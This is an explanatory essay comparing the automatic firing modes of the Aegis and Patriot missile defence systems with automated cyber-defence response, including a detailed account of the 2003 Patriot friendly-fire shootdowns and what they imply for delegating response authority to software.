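# What Aegis and Patriot teach about letting machines respond to cyberattacks

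## Why cyber defence is compared with missile defence

Aegis is the combat system aboard the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. In both, computers use radar to detect and identify objects in the air and calculate how to intercept them. Both also have an automatic mode in which the computers launch interceptors without the crew approving each shot. Armed forces accept such modes because some attacks arrive faster than a crew can decide. Organisations that defend computer networks now face a similar choice. Software can already disconnect a machine from the network, disable an account or block traffic by itself, and these organisations must decide when to allow it.

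The two fields share a difficulty about timing. Someone who approves one shot, or one disconnection, has a particular case in front of them. Someone who approves an automatic mode does not. They authorise the action before the attack, perhaps months before, and cannot know which aircraft will be in the air that night or which computer will look infected. In Breaking Defense's *People, Not Tech* (2016), Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, gave the usual remedy, which is to tell the machine in advance how much it may do on its own. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, describe the same arrangement for electricity grids: people approve the design of the defence software and its constraints, and nobody authorises the individual response at the moment it happens. (Peter Feaver and Kenneth Geers have compared this with nuclear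 command, where presidents authorised some commanders in advance to use the weapons.)

Whoever writes the limits therefore has to consider harmless activity that could trigger a response, as well as the attacks the response is meant to stop. A rule to isolate any computer that starts encrypting files in bulk would stop some ransomware, but it might also isolate the backup server while it encrypts its archive.

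### What a cyber response consists of

A cyber response starts when monitoring software raises an alert about something unusual, such as a login at four in the morning from a country where the company has no staff. An analyst then investigates, mostly to find out whether the alert is real (the employee may be on holiday) and which machines and accounts it touches. Before anyone acts, someone has to weigh the harm the attacker could do against the harm of interrupting people's work.

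Automation has reached the early steps of cyber defence, such as detection, sooner than later ones, such as response. A 2023 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute gives an example. On the eve of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia released HermeticWiper, a program that deletes software a computer needs to start. Within hours engineers had analysed the code and found signatures that security software could use to recognise it, but HermeticWiper was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month into the war. In 2026 the US Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, described a similar gap. He told reporters that the Army was "fantastic at leveraging AI for detection" and asked how to get from there to software that also responds, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

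Defensive actions are either containment or counteraction. Containment takes place inside the defender's own network. The standard example is isolating a computer so that it can no longer reach the machines around it. A defender can also disable an account whose password an attacker has stolen, or block a connection to a suspicious outside address, usually by changing a firewall rule. Counteraction affects a computer outside the network. A defender might disable the server that directs the attack, or delete stolen files from the machine where the intruder has stored them.

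Different people approve containment and counteraction. An operator or the incident commander, the person in charge of the response, normally authorises containment, as Yazdinejad and colleagues describe it, and approval takes minutes to hours if the request has to go up a chain of command. Counteraction is more often a matter for the state. Germany's government plans to let its information security office, its Federal Police and its Federal Criminal Police Office redirect data traffic and read, delete or modify data to fight off attacks, according to *Active cyber defence for Germany* (2026). Most proposals for machine authority would allow much less than this. CSET, for example, confines autonomous cyber defence to the organisation's own network and excludes offensive operations beyond it.

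Containment describes where the defender acts, but its effects can spread beyond the defender's own systems. Blocking an outside address counts as containment because the firewall rule belongs to the defender. However, Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that automatic blocking can affect another operator's service before anyone has told that operator.

### Who may act, and who can stop it

Response authority is the right to take a defensive action, such as firing an interceptor or cutting a computer off the network, without asking anyone else for approval. Some people have more of it than others. A junior analyst may be allowed to isolate a colleague's laptop but need a manager's approval to isolate the payroll server. Defenders have to decide how much of this authority to give software, and over what.

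In semi-automatic mode, the machine recommends and prepares an action but doesn't carry it out until a person, who is said to be "in the loop", authorises it. Patriot crews have worked this way against aircraft. According to Warrior Maven, a defence news site, the Army's manual as of 2020 allowed them to engage planes, helicopters and cruise missiles only by hand. The computers still tracked and identified targets, but a person decided whether and when to fire. In the cyber equivalent, a response platform prepares to isolate a computer but does so only after an analyst confirms the action.

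In automatic mode, the machine acts unless a person stops it. Someone who watches and can intervene is "on the loop". Aegis has such a setting for a heavy raid on a carrier group. Work told Breaking Defense that the crew then lets the machine choose the targets and the number of missiles. In a company network, the equivalent would be software that isolates laptops automatically while an analyst watches and can halt it. CSET lists this ability to redirect or terminate the system among the requirements for trustworthy cyber defence.

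A person is "out of the loop" when they cannot intervene at all, or not in time. A contact mine at sea is a clear example, since nobody approves or prevents the explosion once the mine is in the water. In cyber defence, according to accounts cited in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020), the US National Security Agency developed, or at least sought to develop, a system that would detect malicious traffic, stop it and launch a retaliatory attack by itself.

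People use terms such as "in the loop" loosely, so it helps to check what a given phrase means in practice. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has described the system as having "automated operations" with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", although a person who can only override is on the loop by the definitions above.

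Whether a human is "on" or "out of" the loop also depends on how much time they have to step in. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that if a system acts by default, any action it completes before a human can step in was in practice taken without authority. That seems too strong where a commander has knowingly granted the authority beforehand, but a human still can't supervise an action that is over before they can step in. If grid software isolates part of a substation's network within milliseconds, the operator on duty can perhaps reverse the isolation but could not have prevented it. Work likewise conceded that drivers of cars that brake by themselves are out of the loop for those few seconds. Describing a system as "under human supervision" therefore means little without knowing how long each action takes.

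Automated defences also differ in how they select a response. A fixed rule ties one trigger to one response, such as isolating a computer when a particular signature appears. A software agent assesses the situation and chooses among several responses that people have permitted, such as isolating the computer, blocking only one connection, or setting out a decoy and waiting. People therefore know an agent's possible responses beforehand but, unlike with a rule, not which one it will choose. In July 2026, Yazdinejad and colleagues judged that predefined rules and human oversight still constrained most deployed systems, and that fully agentic defence was largely conceptual or at an early stage. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) find in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that agents trained by trial and error in simulated networks are good at choosing a containment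 action quickly but struggle with networks unlike the ones they trained on, where a wrong choice may disrupt friendly systems.

### A precedent and a warning

Work drew the comparison to show that machine authority was nothing new. He argued that events in missile defence, electronic warfare and cyber move too fast for people, so computers will have to act on their own within strict limits, and he offered the automatic setting on Aegis as something the Navy already had. The argument is strong against anyone who holds that a military should never delegate such decisions, because one already has. It is weaker as evidence of safety, since Work gave no record in the interview of how often crews had used the setting or how often it had erred. He also had a narrow situation in mind, a heavy raid at sea, in which a crew can presume that most of what is coming in fast is hostile. That presumption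 doesn't hold for ordinary traffic on an office network.

Others cite missile defence more for its reputation than for its procedures. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, has called for a "cyber dome", a reference to Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system, and his ministry speaks of a "(partially) automated" defence, according to heise online's *More IT security*. In January 2026 he signed a cooperation pact with Israel, which has its own cyber dome. The Record's *Germany turns to Israel for a ‘cyber dome’ amid rising threats* (2026) describes the Israeli version as a semi-automated system for detecting, analysing and responding to attacks in real time. The German concept is due by the end of 2026, and heise online's *“Cyber-Dome” with blind spots* criticises the government for saying nothing about intelligence data and American technology. Iron Dome's success makes it an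 attractive model, but it does not settle the main question for response authority, which is what actions the German software may take on its own.

The US Army has come close to Work's reasoning, though it does not name Aegis in the published accounts. In April 2026 it held a wargame with executives from 14 technology companies, set in 2027, in which an adversary used AI to launch "salvo after salvo" of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences. Pugh asked afterwards whether human involvement should vary with the situation, with more risk acceptable in a conflict than in peacetime. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that his staff would probably have to work out a "risk acceptance continuum". A ship's crew applies a crude version of this continuum when it switches to automatic mode during a heavy raid. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*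 (2026) reports that Eubank also told reporters that what the Army had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived. The exercise was a seminar, and Breaking Defense reports that it gave no definitive answers. It is good evidence of what officials are considering, but it did not test how well such software would perform.

Some comparisons are with systems other than air defence. An article from AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications, draws a "clear blueprint for cybersecurity" from an Air Force programme that fits F-16 fighters with autonomous controls. A pilot stays aboard and can start or stop particular algorithms in flight. This is a reasonable picture of on-the-loop supervision, but the pilot is watching one aircraft, while a network defender may be watching thousands of machines. Paul Scharre, whose book *Army of None* Deeks quotes, expects only that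 cyberweapons will become more autonomous in the same way as missiles, drones and systems like Aegis. One can accept this forecast about what militaries will build and still think they should not build such weapons.

The same family of weapons also provides the opposite lesson. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes these losses to a mixture of human and machine failures, and says anyone adding autonomy to lethal weapons should learn from them (CNAS 2017). Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) extends the warning to military AI in general, because a misclassification that once came from an engineered identification system can now come from training data. Neither makes a case about cyber defence in particular. Someone who cites Patriot against automatic containment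 is also assuming that the failures came from features that network defence shares, an assumption that needs its own argument.

On another view, the comparison misleads in the other direction, by making cyber look more dangerous than it is. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that removing people from some decisions is easier to justify in cyber, because the failure is "a compromised network rather than a destroyed building". By this reasoning, the caution appropriate to missiles would be excessive for patching software. That is plausible for an isolated office computer, but much less so for a hospital or a power grid. The article itself asks for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

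With Aegis and Patriot, people have given machines this kind of authority, and it has gone wrong. How much either fact should count for a network depends on four questions. The first is which attacks are too fast for a person to handle, and in which a few minutes' delay would do little harm. The second is whether the people who supervise an automated system check its output or come to agree with it out of habit. The third is how well the system can identify its target. A missile battery has to tell a hostile aircraft from a friendly one, and a network defender has to tell an intruder from an employee whose password the intruder may be using. Counteraction also requires knowing whose computer is at the other end. The fourth is whether the action can be undone. Nobody can undo an interception, while an analyst can reconnect a computer in a moment, although the work that depended on it may already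 have stopped.

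## How Aegis and Patriot divide decisions between crew and machine

When a Patriot battery's radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, which is a record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity. The crew doesn't have to do anything for this to happen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what the crew and the computer each do from this point. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose experience with Patriot goes back to the late 1970s.

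The first step is to identify the object. The computer classifies it mainly by its speed and altitude. If it seems to be an aircraft, the system also checks the reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The crew adds information the radar can't supply. For instance, they may know that friendly bombers are due back along the same route.

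The track then needs an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile. An operator can assign it by hand, or the crew can leave it to the computer, and both use the track's location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), lists this setting separately from the one that governs firing. An operator who authorises every shot may therefore be relying on an identification that no person has checked. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, this is how a crew approved firing on the British Tornado in 2003.

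The rules of engagement then determine whether the crew may attack the object. If it is a valid target, the battery either waits for an operator's approval or fires unless someone stops it, depending on the mode. After launch, the missile steers towards the target, and an operator has a short time to abort it in flight. Patriot's PAC-3 missile turns on its own seeker as it approaches and destroys the target by hitting it.

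Aegis handles an approaching object in much the same steps. The ship's radar can search for targets, track more than 100 of them and guide missiles at the same time. The computers classify the track, calculate how to intercept it and choose a weapon. They can do all of this and launch the missile without human intervention, according to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper written at the Naval War College by a Navy commander. In practice, sailors watch every stage from consoles around the ship.

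### Patriot's two modes

Hawley regards semi-automatic mode as a modest advance on Hawk, the missile system that preceded Patriot, because the computer helps more but the operator still runs the engagement. Automatic mode was a much larger change, and it led him to ask an engineer at one of the main contractors where its logic had come from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, the first American system to enter service against ballistic missiles. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s and then gave it up in an early arms control treaty. This history rests on one remembered conversation, but Hawley's criticism of automatic mode does not depend on it, because he objects to how the mode works in crowded airspace.

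His main objection is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", meaning places where operators can influence the logic during an engagement. An operator might trust the computer with most tracks but have doubts about fast ones from the west, where friendly jets are returning. She would like to approve those herself and leave the rest to the machine. If the system doesn't offer that choice, she must either trust it with everything or go back to authorising each shot. Her job in automatic mode is supervisory control, which means watching an automated process and stepping in when it errs, but she has few ways to step in.

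The Army did not rely on this mode at first. In the late 1970s some officers wanted to make it the normal way to fight, but studies that Hawley worked on found it unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. When Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army instructed crews in its guidance not to use it. Patriot had the mode because Safeguard had made it available, and because a war with the Soviet Union might have required it.

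That changed with ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ones, and in 1991 crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because those engagements were too fast and complicated to run by hand. (The number of Scuds Patriot destroyed is disputed.) No crew shot down a friendly aircraft, though Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls. He thinks the Army came home with far too much confidence in the automatic mode. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, 18 years after the Army had told crews to avoid it.

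### Logic built for the edge of space

A person had to start a Safeguard engagement, and after that the system's computers mostly ran the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war. Little besides missiles flies at the edge of space, so there were few friendly aircraft for the computers to misidentify. Failing to fire at a real warhead could also lose a city, which would be far worse than wasting an interceptor on a false alarm.

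Patriot works at lower altitudes, where airliners and the defenders' own aircraft also fly. Montgomery quotes figures from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, showing that in the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misidentified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. It would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on the operators' screens would be friendly aircraft. The same error rate would produce almost no false missiles at the edge of space, because almost no aircraft fly there.

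The second difficulty is ambiguity. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or unclear situations. For example, a battle-damaged aircraft might dive towards its base at high speed with a broken IFF transponder. An algorithm that sorts tracks by speed, altitude and IFF reply may classify it as a missile. A skilled operator might recognise the aircraft, given enough time, but in automatic mode the system fires unless she intervenes soon enough.

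Hawley doesn't rule out letting Patriot fire automatically. He writes that operators who control the system too tightly may be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive together. But he criticizes the Army for adopting Safeguard's logic without considering how different Patriot's surroundings were.

### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis crews can give the computer more detailed instructions. They do this with doctrine statements, rules set in advance that say which tracks the system may treat as threats or engage, and how. Each one is an if-then rule that an operator enters at a console. According to Montgomery, the "if" part can refer to:

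- where the track is, including its range, bearing and altitude
- how it is moving, including its speed, its course and how close it will pass to the ship
- its identity and its reply to IFF
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

The crew can also choose how much of the work to automate. At the manual end, according to Kahn and colleagues, a sailor evaluates each track and assigns its identity. Three kinds of doctrine can take over parts of this work, and the crew can switch on each one separately. One sends IFF challenges to everything within a given area, another assigns identities, and a third clears away tracks that look false, such as those caused by weather. For engagements, a semi-automatic setting called Auto SM, after the Standard Missile that Aegis ships fire, picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, who must engage them by hand. The fully automatic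 setting, Auto-Special, fires at any threat that meets the criteria unless someone halts the engagement.

Montgomery writes that the Navy also deliberately puts a human decision before the launch, partly through the doctrine statements themselves and partly through a Fire Inhibit Switch, which a sailor turns with a key. When the key is off, the launchers are disabled. The switch works even if someone has written a software rule badly. Patriot commanders improvised something similar in 2003 by leaving launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode.

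Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the weapons it is likely to meet in the region where it will operate. It then writes some general statements and some for particular threats, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region. The captain can also change the settings. Off a busy coast in peacetime, he might let the computer identify tracks but keep the launchers disabled. If he expected a raid from one direction, he might turn the key and allow automatic fire in that sector only.

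This flexibility makes the system harder to understand. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators, including a former air defence instructor at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, and found that many did not trust the system to fire by itself, partly because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact. For example, one statement might label as hostile any aircraft that fails to answer IFF, and another might authorise fire at any hostile track within ten miles. Each looks sensible, but together they authorise the ship to shoot down a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder.

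### One rule and two tracks

The following doctrine statement is invented and probably much simpler than a real one. A crew expects sea-skimming missiles from the north-west, so it tells the system to automatically engage any air track that meets all the conditions in the left-hand column.

| Condition | First track | Second track |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 nautical miles | 12 nautical miles | 14 nautical miles |
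| Bearing between 270° and 360° | 310° | 320° |
| Moving towards the ship | Yes | Yes |
| Faster than 450 knots | 540 knots | 300 knots |
| Lower than 500 feet | 50 feet | 9,000 feet |
| No reply to IFF | No reply | Replies with a civilian code |

The first track meets every condition. If Auto-Special is on and the launchers are enabled, the ship fires unless a sailor stops the engagement. At 540 knots the object covers nine nautical miles a minute, so it would reach the ship in 80 seconds. The crew has less time than that to intervene, because the interceptor must launch early enough to meet the missile.

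The second track, probably an airliner, fails on speed, altitude and IFF. Any one of these failures would have been enough to stop the statement from applying, so this statement gives the machine no authority to fire. The aircraft could still be fired on if another statement covers it or the captain decides to engage it by hand.

The same rule can miss a threat or match a friendly aircraft. It would miss a missile identical to the first track but coming from the south, because the crew wrote the rule for a threat from the north-west. A friendly jet flying home from the north-west at 400 feet and 500 knots, with a failed transponder, would match. The crew could protect the jet by excluding a corridor for returning aircraft from the rule, but only if someone thought of this beforehand.

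### Phalanx and the meaning of approval

Phalanx is a gun that defends a ship at short range. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces its origin to 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles. The US Navy accepted it into service at the end of the 1970s, and by 2017 the manufacturers had built more than 850 for over 20 countries.

Weapons of this kind have attracted little opposition. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, does not regard Phalanx as a problem, because it shoots at munitions in fairly controlled surroundings and people can override it. Bode and Watts think this position is too lenient because, in their view, decades of using such weapons have made a very small human role in targeting seem normal.

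Hawley counts Patriot's semi-automatic mode as "in the loop," but Bode and Watts would call it "on the loop" because the machine has already selected the target and the operator only reacts to its choice. They add that when time is short, an operator with the power to approve may in practice have only a brief chance to object.

Choosing a target and approving one are different jobs. Still, requiring approval makes a difference even when an operator is confused or distracted, because her inaction then prevents the shot instead of allowing it.

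### What is public and what is classified

The general workings of both systems are public, though many of the documents are old. Kahn and colleagues base their description of Patriot's modes on a 1987 Army manual. For Aegis, they use a 1991 Navy training manual and a 2003 thesis by Sharif Calfee, a Navy officer, about a computer simulation of a cruiser's air-defence team. (*Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, by Calfee and Rowe, describes a simulation of the same kind.) These documents are good evidence of how the designers divided the work, but weaker evidence of what a crew would find on its consoles today.

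Montgomery says the Aegis radar's error rate in detecting contacts is classified. Any such radar can report objects that don't exist or miss ones that do, especially near a coast or in turbulent air, and she infers that these errors happen often enough to worry operators. Without the error rate, outsiders can't tell whether operators distrust the system too much or too little.

### Army practice and Navy practice

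In the late 1960s the Pentagon examined whether the Army and the Navy could combine the projects that became Patriot and Aegis, and decided that a fully shared system was impractical. The two systems were still similar enough for Kahn and colleagues to use them as a case study in how an organisation shapes automation bias, the unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. They argue that the Army came to favour the machine's decisions, while the Navy came to favour those of its sailors.

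For the Army, they cite the preference for automatic mode and training that relied on "rote drills". Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. In the Navy, several sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Their 1991 training manual also warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty. If an aircraft didn't reply, they were to send as many of their own aircraft as possible to look at it.

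But the same passage told them to assume that the contact was an enemy if it did not reply correctly and time was short. So the Navy taught its crews to doubt the equipment but not to hold fire. This approach did not prevent the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, although the system had identified the plane correctly.

The two services also assign authority to respond at different levels. On a Navy ship, the captain decides whether to use lethal force and can delegate some duties to other officers but remains responsible. Patriot crews, according to Montgomery, are junior and have limited experience. She attributes the difference partly to the systems' missions. A Patriot battery defends a limited area against a known kind of threat, while a ship may face attack from any direction and could start an international crisis by firing mistakenly.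 She still thinks the Navy asks too much of its captains, and that waiting for a human decision grows more dangerous as anti-ship missiles get faster.

A Patriot crew also has less authority than its mode switch suggests. Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force, which withdrew their right to fire even in self-defence after the second shootdown in 2003. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot. A crew may therefore need outside permission to fire even though its battery's machine can fire by itself.

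Kahn and colleagues probably give the Navy too much credit and the Army too much blame. They describe the two automatic modes in identical words, as firing at threats that "meet set parameters" unless a person intervenes, and leave out Hawley's complaint about the machine itself. Doctrine statements let an Aegis crew automate the response to one sector or one kind of target and control the rest themselves. If Patriot offers much less of this, some of the Navy's caution was easier to practise than it would have been for the Army. But the Army did have a choice, because semi-automatic mode had been available since 1984, when the Army itself told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

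## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005). But a battery could fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. Within two weeks, American batteries had shot down a British jet that they mistook for such a missile, and a US Navy jet during what they thought was a ballistic missile attack. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

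### The loss of the Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of two RAF jets returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. (Many accounts give the date as 22 March; it was still 22 March in London.) The pilot and navigator died instantly. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF's inquiry.

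The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their screen, marked as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The track now met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew fired. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, which is unlikely to have made them more sceptical of their equipment.

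US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement. It found no negligence and disciplined no one, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF's board of inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules. But a crew that follows the rules should not be able to shoot down a friendly aircraft. The board identified eight contributing factors.

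| Contributory factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Patriot's classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have |
| Patriot's rules of engagement | They were too weak to stop a crew firing in self-defence at a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little training in identifying false alarms |
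| Autonomous battery operation | The crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance for aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading |

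### How the factors combined

Patriot's computer would classify the Tornado as a missile only if its flight path resembled a missile's and it did not respond to IFF. The criteria covered so many kinds of missile that the jet met the first condition by descending to land. Testers had already found that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or told operators about it in training, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a Texas National Security Review article that draws on Paul Scharre's book.

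The battery received no IFF reply from the Tornado for two reasons, one in the aircraft and one in the battery. Coalition forces used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado didn't reply. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before the engines started and found nothing wrong, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to any challenge during the mission. It thought the IFF power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. Aircraft with failed IFF had a procedure to follow, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

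Mode 1 might have given the Patriot battery a second chance to identify the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. That conclusion is less certain if the power supply had failed, because an unpowered transponder could not have answered in either mode.

Missing equipment probably contributed to two of the factors. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery that had proper voice and data links. They therefore couldn't see the wider picture of who was flying where, and the board believed the missing suite may also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. The board thought that a crew with a fuller picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft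 whose IFF was not working. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, points out that the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. A crew that could see one friendly jet returning might well have questioned whether the object flying with it was a missile.

The planners could have kept the aircraft and the battery apart, but they worked for different headquarters. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Patriot units. Both headquarters had liaison staff, but the board found that the procedures for returning aircraft took no account of where the batteries were or where their missiles could reach. According to the board, the Tornado followed the published speeds and heights, although an early press report had suggested that it strayed from a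 zone cleared for friendly aircraft.

Central Command's announcement mentioned only one of these causes, the failed transponder. The board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. But five of the eight factors concern Patriot and the way the Army used it, and repairing every RAF transponder would have left those five in place for the next aircraft that couldn't reply.

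### What "autonomous" meant

The board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without full links to its headquarters. The phrase does not mean that the machine fired by itself. A crew without full links can still approve every shot, as this crew did.

The board traced the misclassification to the criteria in the computer and held only that the missing links made the crew less likely to notice the mistake. FlightGlobal is less precise, saying that the missing equipment restricted the battery to an "autonomous mode", which "resulted in" the misclassification. The US Army used "autonomous" in the same sense as the board at the time. A briefing by its lessons-learned centre, which Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported in July 2003, urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units" and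 separately recommended that crews operate the systems manually and not leave them on automatic.

The Tornado's loss is poor evidence against automatic fire in particular, because a person had to approve the launch. The only information he could use to contradict the computer came from the computer itself.

### How long the crew had

Published figures for how long the crew had to decide vary. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, and FlightGlobal says less than one. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report on the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes for the whole sequence, from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft.

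Some of these figures may measure different things. The three minutes include the interceptor's flight and, according to The Cove, another IFF challenge. FlightGlobal gives the range as 25 kilometres, so an interceptor averaging a kilometre a second would have needed about 25 seconds of that. Hawley mentions ten seconds in passing, while discussing ballistic missiles, and does not say when the count starts. The board's one-minute figure has the best support, because the board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder.

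Whether the crew had ten seconds or a minute matters for judging them. Nobody can check much in ten seconds. In a minute, they could perhaps have sent a question through the neighbouring battery, although they might not have received an answer.

The board also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so they could probably have avoided the shootdown without being better than the computer at identifying aircraft. But they could not have known that, and if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, they could have lost their radar and possibly their lives by waiting.

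Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, since Patriot's identification problems left them little time or information to overrule the system. He is right that experience would not have supplied the missing data links, but it might have taught crews which classifications tend to change if they wait.

### The F-16 that fired back

On 25 March the radar of another Patriot battery targeted a US Air Force F-16. The pilot assumed the radar belonged to an Iraqi missile battery and fired at it. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter with the Patriot unit, recalled a flash of white light, after which everyone thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire. Nobody was hurt. Ding writes that the pilot destroyed the battery, but a pilot he quotes elsewhere puts the loss at "one radar".

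Government Executive reported that the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the system had misidentified the aircraft as hostile. This would make the incident a clear example of an unsupervised machine. But the report appeared while the military was still investigating, and it does not explain why a battery on automatic did not launch. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention the crew's absence.

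The pilot's response was less surprising than it sounds. The same pilot quoted by Ding complained that nobody had told them where the Patriots were and that "those guys were locking us up on a regular basis". After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, even a pilot who recognised the radar as a Patriot's had good reason to fear it.

### The second look and the F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders began keeping launchers on standby while their batteries stayed in automatic mode. Hawley says they apparently wanted a "second look" before engaging a target.

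| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Nothing fires | The battery fires if an operator approves |
| Automatic mode | Nothing fires | The battery fires unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, an order to bring the launchers to ready only prepares them, but in automatic mode the same order starts an engagement if the system already has a target. An officer who gives the order has to remember which mode the battery is in.

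On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected what it took to be the same missile and concluded that it was itself the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that these reports made everyone involved "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

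The tactical director, the officer directing the engagement from the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Two interceptors launched and destroyed one of the F/A-18s, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's public summary did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, so no one had mistaken the jet for a missile. The interceptor's seeker searched where the missile should have been and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

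According to Ding, such a "ghost track" could arise when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, because their pulses could combine to look like the path of a ballistic missile. This would explain why the false missile was near a real jet. One of Ding's sources is an analysis that Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, described in its title as "an informed guess", so the mechanism is plausible but not established.

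If it is correct, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than it seemed. A second sighting of a missile adds evidence if it is independent of the first, but two radars that interfere with each other can both produce the same error. The crews may have had some warning of this, because Riggs had seen operators puzzling over nonexistent ballistic missiles on their screens.

### Whether anyone decided to fire on the F/A-18

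The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* also reports that an operator fired them. But according to Hawley, the tactical director only wanted the launchers prepared. He either did not know or forgot in the heat of the moment that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

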